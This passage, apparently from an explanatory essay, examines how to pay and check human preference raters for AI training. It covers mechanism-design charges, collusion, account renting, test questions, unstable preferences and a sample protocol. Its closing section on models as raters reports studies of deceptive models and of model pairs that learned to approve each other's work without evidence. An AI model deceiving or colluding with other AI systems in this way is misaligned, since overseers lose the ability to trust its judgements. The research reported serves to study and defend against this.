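*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses payments instead. It considers groups, such as departments of a company, that share one model and its training costs. Each group reports its size and preferences, and the provider trains the model to maximise the total benefit, with a penalty for changing the original model too much. Sun and colleagues show that without payments, groups can usually gain by exaggerating.

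Their solution charges each group for the harm its participation does to the others. Suppose three departments must share either model A or model B, and there is no penalty for changing the original. Two departments have one member each and prefer B, and the third has three members and prefers A. Everyone values their preferred model at 1 and the other at 0. If all three departments are honest, A wins by 3 to 2.

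If one small department claims to have four members, B wins by 5 to 3. Without that department, the others would have chosen A, which is worth 3 to them, while B is worth only 1 to them. The department therefore pays the difference, 2, for a model that is worth 1 to it, so it does better by being honest. By the same reasoning, honesty is best for any single department, whatever the others report.

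Sun and colleagues also tested the payments on Llama 2, with one group that wanted harmless answers and another that wanted humorous ones. A group that exaggerated got a model it liked better, but its charge rose enough that honesty was more profitable. Calculating exact charges requires an extra training run for each group, so the researchers suggest approximations that need less computation, such as stopping those runs early.

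These charges make sense for customers who buy a shared model. They suit hired raters less well, because a developer would have to charge them for influencing its product. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments partly because they consider them impractical in many real applications.

Sun and colleagues' guarantee treats each reporting group as a single player, so it covers collusion within a group but not between groups. If both small departments claim to have four members, B wins by 8 to 3, and the largest department gets the model it didn't want. Neither small department has to pay anything, because B would still have won if only one of them had taken part.

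## Collecting human preference judgements to train AI models

AI developers mostly get their preference data through contractors. Google, for example, uses raters from GlobalLogic. Those raters told The Guardian in September 2025 that pay started at $16 an hour, or $21 for "super raters". Other firms recruit lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs to grade models' answers. One of them, Handshake, began as a job site for graduates, and its AI training revenue now runs at nearly $1 billion a year, according to Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. Developers also ask their own users. ChatGPT, for instance, sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better.

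Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, explain that standard training methods treat each rater's choice as a random draw from the whole population's preferences. These methods need only one label per comparison, and laboratories say little publicly about how often they collect more. Paying raters for agreeing with each other requires at least two labels per comparison, so labelling the same number of comparisons costs at least twice as much.

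Liu, Wang and colleagues describe inspection by experts as the industry's usual quality control. Many raters earn an hourly wage, so a poor inspection result probably hurts them most through lost future work, but it can also cost them money they have already earned. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a worker for Outlier, a rating platform owned by the data company Scale AI, reports earning $20–30, then being suspended for an alleged policy breach and receiving nothing.

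### Shared accounts and shared answers

The best-documented form of cheating is the sale and rental of accounts. Outlier pays more in rich countries, so people elsewhere want accounts registered there. For *Scams and Shadow Workers*, AlgorithmWatch went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups that offered accounts for Outlier, Prolific and similar platforms. One WhatsApp group had about 1,000 members. Workers offered to do the rating for 40–50% of the account's earnings, and used software that made them appear to be in the country where the account was registered.

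A man in Kenya who said he managed a team of raters complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it checks every contributor's identity and investigates suspicious accounts. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* cites internal documents showing that Scale AI has struggled with fraudulent and duplicate accounts for years, and has barred users in some countries from projects to curb cheating.

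None of these reports shows raters agreeing on answers to raise their scores. The people renting accounts seem to want higher wages, and many of them may do the work carefully. The evidence described earlier that some paid raters use language models is stronger, but raters can do that without coordinating. There is little public evidence of deliberate collusion over preference labels, which could mean that such collusion is rare or that few people have looked for it.

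One manager with 40 accounts could still exploit some payment rules. Suppose a contractor pays by Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, and all 40 accounts pick answers by a visible feature unrelated to quality. In the earlier example, careful work scores 0.245 per comparison and takes effort worth 0.10, leaving a net gain of 0.145. In a pool of 1,000 accounts, the manager's accounts would score only 0.02 because they would rarely be matched with each other. In a pool of 100, they would score 0.197, which is more than the net gain from careful work.

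### Which assumptions hold

Unlike a site that reviews plumbers, developers can decide which answer appears first. If they shuffle the order separately for each rater, two raters who always pick the first answer will choose the same text only half the time. Careful raters in the example do so 74.5% of the time, so shuffling makes this simplest form of collusion unprofitable, even under a flat reward for agreement. Shuffling also gives the developer part of the known prior that many payment rules require, because each position is equally likely to hold the better answer.

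Shuffling the order of the two answers doesn't stop raters from agreeing to pick the longer one, because they can identify it in either position. Shuffling also makes both labels equally common, so the developer can't use label frequencies to detect raters who always pick the worse answer, and needs a few comparisons with trusted labels instead.

The assumption that tasks are similar fits less well, because a batch may contain maths problems, poems and medical questions, and people agree much more about some than others. If 95% of people prefer one answer, two honest raters agree 90.5% of the time. If only 60% prefer it, they agree 52% of the time, barely more than chance. A reward for agreement beyond chance is then about 20 times as large on the clear comparisons as on the close ones, so raters have the least incentive to think about the close ones, even though those need the most thought.

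Raters' signals are often not independent either. A team sharing 40 accounts may share opinions, and people who don't understand an answer may all judge it by how confident it sounds. Android Authority reported in December 2024 on concerns that Google's contractors were rating answers outside their expertise, although earlier instructions had let them skip some questions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that stressful working conditions could also push many raters' preferences in the same direction, and propose testing this. If they are right, checking whether raters agree wouldn't reveal the problem.

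It is hard to say how much raters talk to each other after seeing a task. Some of Google's raters told The Guardian that they work in isolation, which would make it harder to compare answers. But a contractor can't stop home workers from messaging each other, and raters in the same room can just talk.

Pay is not linear in the score when a rater earns a fixed wage until the contractor suspends the account. Like the cut-offs discussed earlier, this arrangement can make a safe shortcut more attractive than honest work.

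Trusted answers are available for some comparisons, such as when one response contains a wrong date. They are harder to find when reasonable people disagree, because an expert's preference is then just another opinion.

### Guidelines, values and agreement

Contractors give raters guidelines to make their judgements more consistent. If the guidelines require raters to always mark medical advice without a warning as worse, careful raters will agree on those comparisons without colluding, which is what the developer wants. High agreement alone therefore can't show whether raters followed the guidelines or colluded.

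Guidelines can also make a reward for agreement pay mostly for applying rules rather than for careful judgement. Suppose a simple rule in the guidelines settles 60% of comparisons, and careful raters agree 60% of the time on the rest. They then agree on 84% of all comparisons. A rater who applies the rule and otherwise tosses a coin still agrees with careful raters on 80%. If each match earns a reward of 1, judging the remaining comparisons carefully earns her only 0.04 more per comparison on average.

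A developer could use the conditioned rule described earlier to subtract the agreement that the guidelines explain. That would give raters a better reason to use their judgement, but it would stop paying them for following the guidelines. Changes to the guidelines also cause problems. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* mentions that many raters have to cope with rapidly changing guidelines. Raters who missed the latest change would agree with each other and disagree with everyone else, much as a small coalition would.

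Disagreement about values causes the opposite problem, since it can make honest raters look careless. Suppose 70% of raters prefer blunt answers to personal questions and 30% prefer gentle ones. An honest rater in the minority matches a random peer 30% of the time, while a rater who answers by coin toss matches 50% of the time. A contractor who dismisses everyone below 40% would lose the honest minority and keep the coin-tossers. A minority rater can raise her match rate to 70% by pretending to prefer blunt answers.

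Kong's determinant rule would avoid this penalty if tastes were this simple, because it rewards consistent disagreement as much as consistent agreement. But each pair of raters would have to judge several of the same comparisons, and two people who disagree about bluntness may agree about humour. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* argues more broadly that the idea of one right label for every input fails for subjective matters such as harmful intent.

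### Test questions and bonuses

One recent design pays raters a bonus if they pass hidden test questions. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that good test questions have clear answers and look like the rest of the work. To find candidates, they use a reward model, a program trained to predict human preferences, and choose the comparisons where its predictions are most certain. Among the most certain tenth of comparisons, the model matched the human label more than 90% of the time on most of the six datasets they examined.

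A study of 90 raters recruited through Prolific compared these questions with obvious attention checks, such as a question that tells the rater to select the first option. For each type of question, the study measured the gap in accuracy on the remaining work between raters who got every test question right and those who made at least one mistake. The gap was larger with the realistic questions, so they were better at identifying good raters. The comparison doesn't show how much the bonus itself improved anyone's work.

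This way of choosing questions has a weakness when raters use language models. Questions that are easy for a reward model are probably easy for a chatbot too, so a rater who copies a chatbot's answers is likely to pass. To catch these raters, a developer needs questions that the chatbot gets wrong.

A bonus for passing also encourages raters to do just enough to pass. As the number of test questions grows, the result depends less on luck, so a rater can safely reduce her effort until she is only slightly above the pass mark. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate how much worse off the developer is than if it could observe effort directly. With $n$ checked comparisons, this loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$ under a pass-or-fail bonus and $1/n$ under pay that rises steadily with the score. Going from 100 checks to 400 therefore reduces the loss by about 56% with the pass-or-fail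 bonus and 75% with the steadily rising pay. Both results concern one rater acting alone.

### Checking raters against themselves

Expert checks are inefficient when preferences are close. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that on three of four preference datasets, a developer would need to inspect 100–500 labels per rater to judge reliably how often the rater was guessing. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes the inspector may know exactly what share of people prefer each answer. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, the developer might have to inspect a few hundred of them every week. The developer could hire the experts to do the rating instead.

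One proposal is to show each rater some comparisons twice. Suppose 60% of people prefer one of two answers, and an expert also has a 60% chance of picking it. A careful rater then agrees with the expert 52% of the time, and a rater who answers at random agrees 50% of the time. Telling them apart with a 5% chance of error each way would take nearly 7,000 checks against the expert. If the careful rater gives the same answer twice 90% of the time, 13 repeated comparisons are enough.

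The method assumes that careless raters answer at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer is consistent and passes, so repeated questions offer little protection against a shared shortcut. Repeated questions might help detect shared accounts, since two people taking turns would sometimes contradict each other.

### Comparing models of unequal strength

Developers can't hide test questions among the prompts that their users write, but they can choose which models answer those prompts. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes showing each user two answers, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's answer 74% of the time, a user who clicks at random will choose it 50% of the time, and one who pays attention to half of the comparisons will choose it 62% of the time. An algorithm estimates each user's attention from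 these choices, and the developer discards the least attentive users' labels.

Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users who made 50 comparisons each. A reward model made the attentive choices, and the rest were random. They trained a language model either on all the labels or only on those from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. Filtering increased how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's, by 1 to 6 percentage points in four main tests. When the same model wrote both answers, filtering didn't help, because attentive and inattentive users were equally likely to choose either one.

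The developer has to know how often attentive people prefer the stronger model. A user who chooses it 60% of the time could be fully attentive if attentive people choose it 60% of the time, or attentive only a fifth of the time if attentive people always choose it. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few dozen comparisons to find this rate.

The method can also misclassify users with unusual taste as careless. A user who likes the weaker model's short answers will look inattentive, while one who always picks the longer answer will look careful if the stronger model writes more. The experiment used simulated users, so it couldn't show how often either error happens with real users.

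### Raters without a settled preference

All of these designs assume that raters have a judgement to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, tested this on two public datasets by comparing the ratings that the same person gave to very similar material. They counted two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. This was true of 19.9% of the similar pairs in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with AI models, and 35.7% in PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were.

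The PluriHarms figure should be read cautiously because it comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt was more harmful than the other. The prompts in the other three pairs had the same meaning in different words, yet 16.7% of ratings still differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request.

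PRISM also contains 44 cases in which a person gave clearly different ratings to identical exchanges. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 57% of these, the person had no real preference. For example, someone rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another 32%, the person seemed to have formed a view on the spot, for example about whether a neutral answer on Kanye West was balanced or evasive.

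This instability can change the results. In PluriHarms, leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average. Part of this gap may be a side effect of the scale, since someone who rates everything 100 is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce a better model.

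They report that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, so test questions won't remove them. Payments won't remove them either, because a rater with no preference has nothing truthful to report. If her pay depends on agreeing with other raters, she can gain only by using whatever cue they are likely to use. Letting raters say they have no preference would at least avoid forcing them to invent one.

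### Models as raters

Some developers use language models to judge other models' answers, and peer prediction can be applied there too. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), each model earns a higher score if its answer helps a separate "expert" model predict another model's answer. Training on these scores restored most of the accuracy that a model had lost when trained to deceive, even though the expert was about 60 times smaller. The scores tracked accuracy well in mathematics but hardly at all in the humanities, which is a concern for preference judgements. The paper's theorems cover only models that deceive alone. In one test with four models, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least two models were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest answers often still scored higher when three of the four were deceptive, though not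 in every subject. Models can also learn to collude without being told to. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes pairs of models that learned to approve each other's work without the required evidence, and reports that training reduced this from 65% of episodes to 1%.

### A protocol for one batch

Suppose a developer wants two labels on each of 10,000 comparisons and has 200 raters. As before, a careful rater picks the better answer 85% of the time, a particular chatbot picks it 70% of the time, and careful reading costs 0.10 per comparison. Each rater judges 100 ordinary comparisons, ten test questions and ten repeats, so careful work costs 12 in total. In addition to paying a basic wage, the developer could take the following steps.

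1. Set aside comparisons that depend on taste or values. For these, pay a flat fee, allow "no preference" and keep a record of how opinion divides. This assumes that the developer can recognise such comparisons in advance, and that raters will read them carefully without a bonus and don't want to steer the model.

2. Check raters' identities and assign the remaining comparisons at random. This protects the batch only if nobody controls many accounts. Someone with 40 of the 200 would supply a fifth of the labels, and both labels on about 4% of comparisons.

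3. Shuffle the order of the two answers for each rater. Always picking the first answer then amounts to guessing. Shuffling does nothing about shortcuts based on the text, which the test questions have to catch.

4. Have an expert judge 400 extra comparisons, and run the chatbot on them too. If the expert is right 90% of the time, the two will disagree on about 136. About a fifth of these disagreements will be the expert's mistakes, so ask a second expert to check them all. The second expert should confirm about 100. Use these as test questions, along with 100 on which the first expert and the chatbot agreed. The arithmetic assumes that the experts and the chatbot make independent mistakes.

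5. Give each rater five questions of each kind and pay 4 for every match with the trusted answer. A careful rater should match about 8.2 times out of ten. Someone who guesses or copies the chatbot should match five times, and so earns about 13 less, which is more than the effort saved. With ten randomly chosen questions checked by one expert, the payment would have to be 10 per match. The saving depends on knowing which chatbot raters use. Someone who copies an equally good one with different mistakes would match nearly seven times and come out ahead by cheating.

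6. Show ten of the ordinary comparisons again with the answers in reverse order, and look more closely at raters who contradict themselves more than twice. This assumes that careful raters have stable preferences. Don't pay for consistency, because that would reward any fixed shortcut.

7. Use agreement to investigate raters, not to pay them. Two raters will share only half a comparison on average, so the ordinary work reveals little about any particular pair. If two accounts share payment details, give both the same 30 comparisons, chosen from those that the guidelines don't settle. If honest raters agree on 74.5% of these, they have only about a 1 in 7,000 chance of agreeing on all 30. The check assumes that honest raters make independent mistakes, and that colluders don't notice it and disagree on purpose.

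8. Pay each rater one total after the batch closes, so that nobody can work out which comparisons were tests, and then retire the test questions. Ten raters see each one, so the bonus works as planned only if they don't compare notes before the batch ends.
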